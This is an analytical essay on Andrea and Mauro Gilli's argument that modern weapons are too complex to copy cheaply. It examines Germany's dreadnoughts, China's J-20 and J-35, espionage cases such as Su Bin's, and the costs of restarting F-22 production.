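# Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet": the argument, its cases and its bearing on AI

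## Why complex weapons are hard to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by the brothers Andrea and Mauro Gilli, is an article on whether a rising military power can still catch up with the leader by copying its weapons. It appeared in the Winter 2018/19 issue of *International Security*, a peer-reviewed journal of security studies (volume 43, number 3, pages 141–189). In 2019 Andrea Gilli was a researcher at the NATO Defense College in Rome and Mauro Gilli was a researcher at ETH Zurich.

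Gilli and Gilli argue that copying foreign weapons used to be a fairly cheap and quick way to catch up, but no longer is. Weapons have become so complex, they say, that blueprints, captured hardware and hacked files give a rival only part of what it needs to build them. They test this on Imperial Germany, which matched Britain's new battleship *Dreadnought* within a few years, and on China, whose J-20 stealth fighter they judge inferior to the American F-22 after some twenty years of work.

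### The advantage of backwardness

The Gillis dispute an old assumption in the study of international relations, that imitating a rival's weapon costs less and takes less time than innovation. Imitation here means reproducing the weapon's performance by any mix of study, purchase and theft. The assumption applies Alexander Gerschenkron's idea of an "advantage of backwardness" to weapons. Gerschenkron, an economic historian, argued that latecomers develop faster because they can borrow what the leaders paid to invent. On this view, the imitator skips much of the cost of research, avoids the leader's dead ends, and can spend what it saves on improving the design.

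Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the balance of power, wrote that competition makes the weapons of the major contenders "look much the same all over the world". Robert Gilpin, who studied the rise and fall of great powers, saw a historical tendency for the dominant state's military techniques to spread to other states. Neither said much about how the copying happens. Both belong to the realist school, and Robert Farley, discussing Gilli and Gilli's article in *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (The Diplomat, 2019), observed that realists have long expected military technology to spread fairly smoothly among great powers that want it.

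More recent writers gave reasons to expect the spread to speed up. Globalisation has carried industrial skills around the world. Many advanced components are now dual-use, meaning that they have civilian as well as military uses, and a buyer can find them on the open market. Hackers can carry off design files by the terabyte. Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, warned that cyber espionage could lead to "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". The political scientist Michael Horowitz suggested that military technology might become increasingly "lootable", with armed forces quickly reverse engineering other countries' systems, that is, taking a finished product apart to learn how to make it. (Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh later took issue with the Gillis in the same journal, in *Correspondence* (2019).)

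Gilli and Gilli accept much of the history behind this view, but they reject extrapolating from it to modern weapons. In 1905 most of the Japanese navy's warships were British-made. Japan bought foreign examples, tested them exhaustively and improved on them, and by 1912–13 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. In the 1930s Germany went from having no significant aircraft industry to the forefront of aviation in about three years. Japan tried again in the 1980s and 1990s, when it was one of the richest and most technically advanced countries in the world and had collaborated with the United States on weapons for decades. The fighter it produced, the F-2, was no better than the American F-16C on which it was based and cost at least twice as much to produce.

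They also raise a simple puzzle for the older view. If copying is easy, why does any state pay to go first?

### Where the complexity comes from

The most visible change is in the number of parts. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s, and 300,000 by the 2010s.

The parts have also become harder to make. In the 1900s and 1910s, a self-taught mechanic could design and assemble an aircraft engine in a repair shop. In a turbofan, the type of jet engine that powers modern fighters, a variation of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can affect whether the system works. Software has grown faster than hardware. The F-4 Phantom II of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 of 2006 had 1.7 million, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Gilli and Gilli cite a defect rate of 5.9 per 1,000 lines for the US aerospace industry in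 2000 in a shorter companion piece, *Military Technology* (2019). At that rate, the Phantom's code would contain about six defects and the F-35's about 33,000. The real numbers surely differ, since the rate is an industry average for a single year, but the increase helps explain why software now causes most of the delays in big weapons programmes.

Complex weapons are also hard to copy because of the conditions in which they must work. The SR-71 Blackbird, an American aircraft that flew at three times the speed of sound, heated up to more than 600°F from friction with the air. Lockheed had to develop special fuels, hydraulic fluid, sealants, paints, plastics and wiring for it, as well as new manufacturing tools. A military aircraft must also contend with enemies who keep improving their ability to find and destroy it.

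Having more parts makes a weapon harder to copy because parts interfere with one another. If any two parts can conflict, a machine with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible conflicts. That is 44,850 for a machine with 300 parts and about 45 billion for one with 300,000, so a thousand times as many parts creates about a million times as many possible conflicts.

Growth of this kind is quadratic. Gilli and Gilli mostly call it "exponential", which strictly means much faster growth, such as a quantity that doubles with each part added. The word would fit if they counted conflicts among groups of any size, because *n* parts form roughly 2ⁿ groups, but only a small fraction of those groups could matter in a real aircraft, and they don't attempt such a count. Quadratic growth is enough for their argument.

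A more serious qualification is that good engineers divide a machine into modules that meet only at a few defined points, so that not every part affects every other. If the same 300,000 parts are sorted into 300 sealed modules of 1,000 parts each, each module contains 499,500 internal pairs, or about 150 million across all the modules. The 300 modules add another 44,850 pairs among themselves. This reduces the total number of pairs by a factor of about 300.

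The Gillis reply that a jet fighter resists this treatment because its subsystems are so tightly integrated that designers can hardly separate them into independent modules. In their reply to Farley in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they write that when Lockheed's engineers added radar-absorbing material to the U-2 spy plane, the change spoiled its aerodynamics, and the first test destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot. Mauro Gilli gave another example when Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat interviewed the brothers in March 2019: a perfect component may resist corrosion less well because of the electrochemical potential between it and the part next to it. However, "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" does not measure where a real fighter falls between fully modular and fully integrated, so the arithmetic above illustrates the mechanism but not its strength.

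The Gillis attribute most of the difficulty to systems integration, the work of making many advanced parts function together as one reliable system. Aegis, the US Navy's air and missile defence system, is their best evidence that access to parts is not enough. More than 75 per cent of its components are dual-use. The Navy fielded it in 1983, but when France, Germany, Italy and Britain set out in the 1990s to develop something similar, they needed two decades and failed repeatedly before they succeeded.

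### Absorptive capacity

Copying a weapon beats inventing one only if the copier can acquire the necessary equipment and skills fairly easily and get the innovator's know-how before the weapon goes out of date. Gilli and Gilli argue that both conditions held around 1900 and that neither holds now.

Economists and management scholars use the term "absorptive capacity" for the laboratories, factories, skilled staff and past experience that an organisation needs to use outside knowledge. A century ago, an industrial country already had most of the capacity it needed to copy a weapon. Until the Second World War, a submarine builder needed reliable diesel engines, competent welding and an efficient hull design. Well into the late 1930s, an aircraft designer needed to understand aerodynamic structure and hydraulic controls. Since then, weapon makers have also come to need electronics, computer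 science, materials, communications, atmospheric science and human physiology, and the margin for error in each field has shrunk.

The capacity has also become specific to weapons. In the First World War, car makers used their existing factories to make aircraft and tanks, and Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. No car maker could do that today, because a stealth aircraft needs radar ranges, supersonic wind tunnels, specialists in radar-absorbing coatings and test pilots with combat experience, and almost none of this has a civilian use. The aircraft must also be built very precisely, since three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface are enough to spoil its low visibility to radar. Shipyard workers need six to eight years to reach 90 per cent of their peak productivity, and the hardest jobs in submarine design call for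 a doctorate and at least ten years of experience. Experience in one branch of weapons-making may not carry over to another, since firms that integrate aircraft can struggle with ships.

Gilli and Gilli use the submarine propeller to show what happens without this capacity. The US Navy had developed propellers that made its submarines much quieter. With help from John Walker's spy ring, the Soviet Union learned how to manufacture them. But making them required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any Soviet industry had, so the stolen information was of little use by itself.

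A later case complicates this lesson. In the early 1980s, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, agents working through a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB covertly bought advanced milling machines that could cut smoother and therefore quieter propellers. Toshiba Machine of Japan supplied the machines and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied the computer-driven controller. The 1983–84 deal was worth $17 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba: Soviets Already Had Technology*. Toshiba's managers filed false reports with the Japanese government to get the sale through. The company, which had an interest in playing down the sale, later claimed that the Soviets already had comparable French equipment.

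The propeller case strongly supports half of the argument, because blueprints were not enough. But the missing capacity could be bought, at least in part, for very little compared with the cost of a submarine. A single machine tool is much easier to buy than a workforce with thirty years of experience. Still, the example suggests that the barrier to entry depends partly on how well the countries that own the tools control their exports, a factor to which the Gillis give little weight.

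### Tacit and organisational knowledge

The other condition concerns tacit knowledge, which people gain by experience and cannot fully write down. Gilli and Gilli argue that around 1900 engineers could write down most of what mattered. Ford let outsiders publish how its assembly line worked, and other industries adopted the method from print. Teams developing modern weapons make thousands of choices by trial, judgement and tinkering, and many of the reasons are never recorded in the drawings. A manufacturing engineer with thirty years' experience may know that one design will be easier to build than another without being able to explain why. The former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors say that knowledge of this kind can hardly be stolen, because it cannot be written down.

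Stolen files therefore come with gaps. Mauro Gilli told Gady that the designs may be out of date, may contain instructions that look wrong or make no sense to an outsider, and may leave out how to assemble the parts or produce a given material. A copy can fail over details as small as the chemical composition of a rubber seal or the diameter of a cooling hole in an engine.

Stealth is a useful test of this because much of the science is public. A Soviet physicist explained in a journal in 1962 how to reduce radar reflections, and American engineering professors have published on the subject since the 1980s. Russia and China also examined the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft lost over Serbia. Yet in 2019, thirty years after the American B-2 stealth bomber entered service, no other country had fielded anything like it, as the brothers pointed out in their reply to Farley. The slow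 spread could instead mean that few countries have wanted such a bomber badly enough to pay for one.

Their most striking example comes from the United States itself. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, which the Navy carries on its submarines, and needed to make Fogbank again. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the agency had kept few records from the 1980s, that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and that only a small pilot plant remained of the old production line. In March 2007 the NNSA discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the agency did not produce the first refurbished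 warhead until September 2008, a year late.

Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the attempt failed because their new plant produced a purer material than the old one had. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret*, drawing on a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reports that the warhead depended on an impurity in the original Fogbank, so the NNSA had to revise its process until the product was as impure as before. A foreign spy who had stolen those records would presumably have made the same mistake and been much less likely to find it.

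Gilli and Gilli get some details of this example wrong, though, which affects how much it proves. They say the Navy failed to remake Fogbank, but the Navy was the customer. They put the cost at more than $90 million. GAO counted $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on developing a substitute and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant on standby; the higher total probably includes the substitute twice. The warning that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often a false assumption comes from the NNSA's own review of an earlier warhead programme, but they present it as GAO's conclusion about Fogbank.

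More important, GAO put much of the blame on management. The new plant opened about a year late because of an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules, and GAO noted that this delay matched the programme's delay almost exactly. The NNSA denied ever forgetting how to make Fogbank. In a statement that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduced in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency conceded only that the loss of experienced staff had complicated the job. The impurity is good evidence for tacit knowledge, but the lost year and the $69 million are weaker evidence because a better-run agency might have avoided much of both.

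Even when people hold the knowledge a rival needs, it may be spread across so large a team that no one member can take it away. Gilli and Gilli call this organisational knowledge. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, the head of Lockheed's Skunk Works design shop, had a leading part in the U-2 and the SR-71, but he thought the F-117 would never fly because its faceted shape was aerodynamically hopeless. He was right about the shape. The aircraft could not even taxi straight without software that adjusted its controls every few microseconds, and that software drew on more than twenty years of work by dozens of people in a field that was not Johnson's. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A defector from a team that large would bring only a small part of what the team knows.

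Cooperation, like theft, may not give a country the knowledge to build a complex weapon on its own. The companion piece gives the example of Spain, which set out to build its own submarine, the S-80, after long cooperation with France. When the project was nearly complete, Spanish engineers found that the submarine's weight was out of balance and that it would not resurface after submerging. They had to lengthen the hull, which then required a bigger dock. Design software has not made up for a lack of experience either. Computer tools failed to predict an aerodynamic problem in the American F/A-18 fighter, and its engineers solved it through experience and extensive testing.

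### Political will, time and money

The brothers told Gady that most of the criticism they heard came from political scientists, while engineers, company managers and military staff largely agreed with them. The most common objection was that a state with enough political will to catch up will find the money and the people, as the Soviet Union under Stalin seems to prove.

Mauro Gilli replied that a government's determination cannot replace experience, which takes years to build. China had worked on turbofan engines for fighters since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the decade before the interview, yet its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests, and its engineers did not know why. The Soviet Union's early successes owed a lot to the simpler technology of the time, and by the 1970s the same approach was no longer enough to keep up with the United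 States.

This argument is persuasive about how quickly a country can catch up, but less so about whether it eventually will. A determined government can fund work on engines for decades, and the country gains experience by doing that work. The two sides are closer than they sound, because both can accept that a determined state may eventually succeed. They still disagree about how long that takes and whether copying saves much time.

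A country can also avoid the problem by building a counter-system, a weapon that defeats a rival's platform instead of matching it and is often much cheaper than its target. Gady raised this objection with the brothers, noting that an anti-ship missile costs between a couple of hundred thousand dollars and a little over a million, while the newest American aircraft carrier costs more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli called the objection valid. But the United States can build counter-systems too, and China has gone on building carriers, fighters and attack submarines, which suggests that its leaders do not think missiles are enough. The article's argument covers those platforms much more than it covers missiles.

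Gilli and Gilli write that neither China nor any other country is "destined to fail" in closing the gap, and Mauro Gilli repeated in the interview that imitation is still possible. They claim, however, that a rising power can no longer catch up at a fraction of the leader's cost and in a fraction of the leader's time. An excellent Chinese fighter might therefore refute their claim, but only if China developed it quickly or cheaply.

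## The two tests: Germany's dreadnoughts and China's J-20

Gilli and Gilli test their claim on two rising powers that each tried to match the leading weapon of the day. Germany tried to match *Dreadnought*, which entered service in 1906, and China tried to match the F-22, which entered service in 2005. Andrea Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, that they chose these cases because both countries were ambitious great powers, both weapons could affect a regional balance of power, and defence circles in the United States and East Asia had become obsessed with whether the J-20 meant that China had caught up.

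### Why these two cases

If access to foreign knowledge makes copying easy, as the older view holds, China should have caught up faster than Germany did. Gilli and Gilli call this comparison an easy test for the older view and a hard test for their own. If a theory fails even when conditions favour it, there is little reason to trust it in harder cases.

| | Germany, 1890–1916 | China, 1991–2018 |
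|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 88 per cent | 3,092 per cent (to 2017) |
| Military spending | Doubled | Rose about tenfold, from $23 billion to $228 billion (to 2017) |
| Domestic politics | The navy held down costs to keep its political support | Little internal opposition |
| Competing demands | An army to face France and Russia | No serious land threat after the Soviet collapse |
| Starting point | Little more than a decade of experience in building warships by 1906 | Experience only with Soviet fighter designs of the 1950s and 1960s |
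| Foreign know-how | Limited, and often ignored | Massive, through trade, joint ventures and espionage |
| Result | Rough parity within three to five years | Still behind after about twenty years |

The growth figures make China look stronger than it was. A rise of 3,092 per cent over 26 years is 14 per cent a year, faster than the Chinese economy grew in real terms, so the number presumably includes inflation and exchange-rate changes. Very fast growth is also a sign of a low starting point. China was poor in 1991, while Germany in 1906 was already one of the most industrialised countries in the world. China therefore had a larger gap to close, although it also had more money and more stolen files than Germany ever did.

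### Germany and the dreadnought

*Dreadnought*'s main armament consisted entirely of big guns, which gave it the firepower of two or three older battleships. It was also faster, because steam turbines replaced the piston engines of earlier ships. (Turbines need boilers to supply their steam, though Gilli and Gilli write that turbines replaced boilers.) Better guns and the first fire-control systems, which helped gunners aim at distant moving ships, extended the range of naval combat from a few thousand yards in 1905 to between 12,000 and 20,000 yards in 1916.

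Germany started well behind, buying most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and its own battleships were still clearly inferior when *Dreadnought* appeared. Kaiser Wilhelm II made things worse by repeatedly interfering in ship design. So did Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme and opposed more capable battleships because their cost might break up the domestic coalition that supported his fleet. The navy had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903, yet German yards went on developing obsolete designs until late 1905. Tirpitz also obstructed German research on turbines. Until 1910, the navy designed its fire control for battles at around 6,000 yards.

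Germany caught up anyway. By 1910–11 even German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines, some better than Britain's. After *Dreadnought* appeared, the German navy began work on a new fire-control instrument, which performed about as well as the best British rangefinder, bought for comparison. Britain kept upgrading its equipment, but by early 1915 the German system was as accurate at 20,000 yards as Britain's nine-foot rangefinders were at 15,000–16,000. German armour and shells were better too. Six inches of armour from Krupp, the German steelmaker, protected a ship about as well as eight inches from the Harvey company in Britain.

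Armour and shells are weak evidence about imitation, though, because Germany was using its own strengths. Krupp already knew how to make excellent steel plate, and the German chemical industry supplied better propellant. Gilli and Gilli treat this as part of their explanation, because civilian industry could still support weapons-making then and, they argue, no longer can to the same degree. Beijing evidently still hopes for some of the same benefit. *Guns and butter*, an article on the transfer of knowledge between defence and civilian industry, traces China's efforts to combine the two back to the era of Deng Xiaoping. Xi Jinping has since raised the status of the policy, now called "military-civil fusion".

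Turbines and fire control are the better examples of catching up, and in both Germany had some direct access to British technology. A British company set up a turbine plant in Germany, although Tirpitz did little to pass its know-how on to German firms. The German navy could also buy Britain's best rangefinder. Still, Germany obtained far less than China later did.

Gilli and Gilli use the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the largest naval battle of the First World War, to compare the British and German fleets in combat. They report 117 British hits, or 2.45 per cent of shells fired, and 83 German hits, or 2.3 per cent, and conclude that the two fleets were roughly equal in technology. Those rates imply about 4,800 British shells and 3,600 German ones. With so few hits, chance alone could easily shift the gap between the two rates by half a percentage point in either direction, so the figures are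 consistent with equal gunnery or a moderate advantage for either side.

Hit rates also depend on more than equipment. The Gillis note that German fire started well and got worse while British fire improved. They attribute this to better British drilling, tactics and experience. Changes in light and smoke, or damage to the German ships, could have produced the same pattern, so the instrument tests are better evidence of technical parity than the battle is.

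### The J-20 against the F-22

The F-22 is stealthy, and its engines allow supercruise, which is sustained supersonic flight without the heavy fuel use of afterburners. They also provide thrust vectoring, which redirects the exhaust to turn the aircraft. The F-22's software merges data from many sensors into one picture for the pilot. Together, these features should let the pilot see an enemy and shoot before the enemy knows the F-22 is there.

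China drew on a great deal of foreign technology and expertise in trying to match the F-22. Hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and reached about fifty terabytes of data, including designs for American stealth fighters. China also recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace organisations. Earlier, it had gained access to Rolls-Royce turbofans in the 1970s, Israeli advice on radar and fire control in the 1980s, and American F-16s through Pakistan. After the Cold War, Russia licensed China to build the Su-27 fighter and trained Chinese workers to assemble it. Most of the world's big makers of jet engines and aircraft electronics opened operations in China.

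The J-20, which entered service in 2017, looks a lot like the F-22, but Gilli and Gilli argue that the resemblance is misleading. Features on its sides and rear make it much easier to detect by radar and by its heat. Its canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, help with stability but make it more visible to radar from the front. The Gillis regard the canards as a sign of poor design that later work can improve only marginally.

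The canards may also mean that Chinese engineers were not trying to copy the F-22 very closely. A team with the American drawings and no ideas of its own would have had little reason to add canards. If China wanted an aircraft for somewhat different work, the differences from the F-22 don't by themselves show that it tried to copy the F-22 and failed. The Gillis' explanation, that China could not fully copy American stealth and had to experiment instead, is also plausible, and we can't tell from the aircraft's shape which explanation is right.

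The engines are much stronger evidence. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines from 2010 to 2015, yet the J-20 prototypes flew with underpowered Russian ones, and the first aircraft in service had older Chinese ones that offered neither supercruise nor thrust vectoring. The engine China wanted for the J-20 was still failing in tests. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, where China displays its best aerospace work, three of the four J-20s that performed had gone back to Russian engines, probably because China did not trust its own. The defence specialists Tai Ming Cheung, Thomas Mahnken and Andrew Ross put Chinese engines one to two generations behind the leaders.

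Gilli and Gilli have little evidence on the J-20's software, because little is public about its radar and sensors. They therefore reason from the flight-control software, which is easier to write. Chinese media reported problems with it, so they infer that the harder software is probably worse. But they also say that software causes most of the delays in advanced weapons everywhere, so reported trouble with a new fighter's flight controls is weak evidence of how well China can build a radar.

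Two older Chinese fighters are a more direct test of copying, because China had the original of each to work from. In 2004 China broke its licensing agreement with Russia and began making its own version of the Su-27, the J-11. At one point the J-11's Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, compared with 400 for the Su-27. In 2016 China bought 24 Su-35s, a heavily upgraded descendant of the Su-27, though its reasons are unknown.

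The J-15, a carrier-based fighter, was reverse-engineered from the Russian Su-33, a design more than thirty years old that China obtained from Ukraine. It could take off from the carrier with only half its fuel or only four missiles. Chinese media called it a "flopping fish", and after several fatal accidents China began looking for a replacement. Gilli and Gilli blame weak engines for the limited load. The carrier was also partly responsible, because it launched aircraft from a ramp instead of a catapult, which restricts any fighter's take-off weight.

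In both cases China owned the finished aircraft, and for the Su-27 it also had Russian instructors, yet its versions were worse, with problems that the original designers had already solved.

### Time and cost

Gilli and Gilli also argue that China saved little by imitation. They cite an estimate by Gabe Collins and Andrew Erickson that a J-20 costs $100–120 million, against about $143 million for an F-22. They calculate a saving of 14 to 20 per cent, but this is an arithmetic error, as the difference is $23–43 million, or 16 to 30 per cent. Harvard's Belfer Center writes in its online summary of the article that imitation "no longer saves time or money", but by Gilli and Gilli's own figures China saved some money, even if the J-20 is the lesser aircraft.

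The price of each aircraft is a poor guide to the savings from imitation, because a copier hopes to avoid research costs, and most of those fall before production starts. Rogoway and Trevithick (2018), in *Here's The F-22 Production Restart Study The USAF Has Kept Secret*, put the cost of the F-22 programme at about $70 billion, of which roughly $30 billion went on development and other one-off costs. A fair comparison would need the equivalent figure for the J-20, which the Gillis don't have. Cheaper Chinese labour could also explain part of the J-20's lower price.

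The comparison of development times has a similar problem. The F-22 took about twenty years to enter service, and so did the J-20, which China began in the late 1990s, so China appears to have saved no time. By the same measure, Germany saved none either, since Britain built *Dreadnought* in little more than a year and Germany needed three to five years to match it. The Gillis make Germany look quick by counting the five decades of British experience behind *Dreadnought*, but they don't count the decades of American experience behind the F-22.

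China also began with designs from the 1950s and 1960s. It developed a stealth fighter, though an inferior one, in the time the United States took to develop the F-22, which may mean that foreign knowledge helped a lot. Judging how much it helped would require knowing how long China would have needed without it, and nobody knows that. The firmer difference between the two cases is that Germany reached parity within a few years, while China had not reached it by 2018, after twenty years.

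### The price of restarting the F-22

Gilli and Gilli use the United States to answer the objection that a more advanced country would have done better than China. The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and the Air Force later estimated that restarting production would cost about $10 billion. In their view, this is what the country would have to pay to copy its own technology from only six years before.

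Most of that money had another purpose. The study that Rogoway and Trevithick obtained under the Freedom of Information Act breaks the total of $9.869 billion down as follows:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Redesigning four subsystems | $5.768 billion |
| Additional government costs | $1.498 billion |
| Requalifying suppliers of parts and materials | $1.218 billion |
| Other restart costs | $1.156 billion |
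| Refurbishing production tools | $228 million |

Redesign accounts for 58 per cent. The radar and the engine were no longer in production, the software package needed replacing, and the fourth subsystem was a placeholder in case something else turned out to be obsolete. A company that knows how it made a radar in 2005 may still have to redesign it because nobody sells the parts. The Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22* reported that Heather Wilson, then Secretary of the Air Force, described the $7–10 billion as initial work "such as machining and tooling", but tools were among the smallest items, and about 95 per cent of them still existed.

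An earlier estimate by RAND, a research organisation that advises the Air Force, comes closer to isolating the cost of lost know-how. RAND assumed that the Air Force would store the tools and build 75 more aircraft of the existing type after a gap of at least two and a half years. The one-off cost of restarting production was only $307 million in 2010 dollars, but the average aircraft would cost $233 million, compared with $183 million if production had never stopped. Over 75 aircraft, the increase comes to about $3.7 billion.

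Some of that increase comes from lost know-how, since new workers have to learn the job, and some from building fewer aircraft a year at first. RAND's *Ending F-22A Production* (2010) found that the main contractors expected few suppliers to go out of business in a two-year gap, but considered about a fifth of them at high risk of problems that could make them unavailable. The contractors worried particularly about finding skilled workers with security clearances. RAND also cited its own 1993 study of eleven aircraft, helicopter and missile programmes, in which the length of a gap did not correlate with later production costs. If know-how faded steadily, production should have cost more after longer gaps.

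Andrea Gilli told Gady that experience in defence production is lost quickly when nobody uses it. The RAND figures give this some support, since they show a cost increase of up to 27 per cent per aircraft. The $10 billion figure gives it much less. Rogoway and Trevithick also doubted the total, calling the one-off costs "peculiarly high" at roughly half the entire development cost of the B-21 stealth bomber. They also report that the Air Force did not consider whether the F-35's parts and suppliers could make a restart cheaper.

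### How far two cases can go

Robert Farley wrote in The Diplomat that the article could overturn scholarly thinking about how military technology spreads. Horowitz and colleagues debated it with the Gillis in the journal's Fall 2019 issue.

Two cases are not much evidence for so large a claim. Battleships and stealth fighters differ enormously in complexity, as the argument requires, but Germany and China differ in other ways too. Germany was a leading industrial country with first-rate steel and chemicals. Perhaps only countries near the technological frontier catch up quickly, whatever the period. Japan's disappointing F-2 fighter counts against this explanation, because Japan was near the frontier in the 1980s and still struggled, while the much less advanced Japan of 1912 had succeeded. Gilli and Gilli give that comparison only a few sentences, though it holds the country constant and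 so avoids the main weakness of comparing Germany with China.

The two cases also rest on very different evidence. Historians have had a century to study the German navy, whereas the J-20 is a secret weapon still in development. The claims that China rushed it into service despite known shortcomings and that engineers could not explain the engine failures both come from anonymous Chinese sources. They may be right, but outsiders can't check what they say, and people who leak to the press about a weapons programme may have reasons to make it look bad. China's use of Russian engines at Zhuhai and its purchase of Su-35s are better evidence because both were public.

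The timing of the Gillis' judgments also matters. They judged Germany's ships on the record of years of service and a major battle, but they judged the J-20 about a year after it entered service, when it had engines that China meant to replace.

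## The F-35, the J-31 and China's fighters since 2019

Since 2019 China has fitted its J-20s with new engines, built several hundred of the jets and brought a second stealth fighter into service. The second fighter began as the Shenyang Aircraft Corporation's J-31, also called the FC-31. It looks so much like the American F-35 that people often cite it as proof of what espionage can do. Gilli and Gilli did not use it as a test case, so it is a useful check on their argument.

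### What the hackers took

In April 2009, Gorman, Cole and Dreazen reported in the Wall Street Journal (*Computer Spies Breach Fighter-Jet Project*) that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35's design and electronics. The intruders had been breaking in since at least 2007, through the networks of two or three contractors. They did not reach the most sensitive material, which was on computers with no internet connection. They encrypted the data as they copied it, so investigators could not tell exactly what was taken. Former officials thought the attacks came from China, but the Chinese embassy denied it.

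More details came out in January 2015, when the German magazine Der Spiegel published documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). The Diplomat's *New Snowden Documents Reveal Chinese Behind F-35 Hack* (2015) described an NSA slide on Chinese hacking. It listed stolen F-35 data, including the number and types of radar modules, methods of cooling the engine's gases, and maps of how the rear of the aircraft heats up. The slide also covered the F-22, the B-2 bomber, a space-based laser and, as the Washington Free Beacon reported, the personnel records of 33,000 Air Force officers.

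The well-known figure of fifty terabytes is this slide's total for everything the hackers took. Nobody has published the fighters' share, though a reader of Gilli and Gilli could easily take all fifty terabytes to be fighter blueprints. Gilli and Gilli's dates for the intrusions, 2007, 2009 and 2011, are uncertain too. Gorman and colleagues described F-35 break-ins at contractors in 2007 and 2008, so 2009 may be the year of their article. That article is too early to confirm an intrusion in 2011, and the slide is undated.

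The prosecution of Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, provides firmer evidence about particular documents. Su pleaded guilty in March 2016 to conspiring with two people in China from 2008 to 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. His partners were Chinese military officers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*. One of them sent Su lists of files on American companies' computers, and Su chose which to steal. In one 1,467-page list, he highlighted 146 files and folders.

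Most of what they took concerned the C-17, a transport aircraft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) identifies two trade secrets about the fighters. One was the F-35's flight test plan. Lockheed Martin spent nearly 60,000 hours on it, and Su translated it into Chinese. The other was a training presentation of more than 140 pages about the launcher that ejects missiles from inside the F-22. The FBI showed the presentation's author five images of it from the hacker's emails.

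Both documents were valuable. The launcher presentation's author told the court that a reader could reverse engineer much of the work behind it. The test plan is a bigger problem for the Gillis' argument, because it recorded some of Lockheed's engineering judgements about what to test, with which techniques and on how many aircraft. But Lockheed wrote the original while it was still designing the F-35, so a thief would have learned which questions its engineers meant to ask but few of the answers.

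Su wrote in emails quoted by AIN (2016) that the F-35 material would let China "catch up rapidly with U.S. levels" and soon "stand easily on the giant's shoulders". But he hoped to sell what the group stole, so he had a reason to exaggerate its value. In another email, quoted in Defense One's *US arrests Chinese aerospace exec in hacking conspiracy* (2014), he complained that a Chinese aircraft company was "too stingy".

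Kidwell makes a stronger claim in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, a history of the case by the US Air Force's investigative service. She writes that the stolen material, much of it unclassified, let China reverse engineer many aircraft components and save "much time and money". She gives no figures, though, and is mainly describing the C-17.

Stolen data can also help a country that never builds a copy. Knowing how the F-35's radar works and where its engine heats the airframe makes the aircraft easier to jam or detect. Officials made a similar point to Gorman and colleagues in 2009. Missing assembly instructions matter much less here, so the Gillis' argument against espionage as a way to copy aircraft doesn't show that espionage is useless for countering them.

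### From the J-31 to the J-35

The public evidence that stolen files went into the J-31 is circumstantial. The hackers were inside contractors' networks by 2007, and the J-31, which looks like an F-35, first flew in 2012. The Diplomat reported in 2015 that experts had long seen the F-35's influence in both the J-31 and the J-20. The more specific claims are about the J-20. The Washington Free Beacon reported that US intelligence agencies believed China had used F-35 secrets to build it. Edson and Saunders write in *Rightsizing the PLA Air Force* (2025), a US National Defense University article, that stolen designs "reportedly" informed it.

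The J-31's similar shape is weak evidence by itself that it was copied from the F-35. Any designer who wants to deflect radar waves away from the radar that sent them will line up the aircraft's edges, tilt its tail fins and carry its weapons inside. The J-31 also has two engines where the F-35 has one, so Shenyang could not simply have reproduced the American structure. Photographs show almost nothing of the features that the Gillis consider hardest to copy, such as coatings, engine parts and software. The head of Shenyang's parent company boasted that the J-31 would "finish it off in the sky", referring to the F-35, but most aviation experts doubted this.

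The J-31 flew with Russian engines in 2012 and then had trouble finding a buyer. As Edson and Saunders explain, the Chinese air force chose the larger J-20, so Shenyang adapted its aircraft for export and for possible use on carriers. The carrier version entered service as the J-35 in September 2025, with Chinese engines. According to Balestrieri's *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters* (2026), the new carrier *Fujian* launched a J-35 by electromagnetic catapult during sea trials, which made China the second country with a carrier-based stealth fighter. The J-35A is a land-based version.

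The J-31 took thirteen years to get from its first flight in 2012 to service as the J-35, while the F-35 took about nine, from 2006 to 2015. This is limited evidence that stolen designs save little time, because some of the delay came from the lack of a customer and the J-35 is more capable than the 2012 prototype. A well-funded programme might have gone faster.

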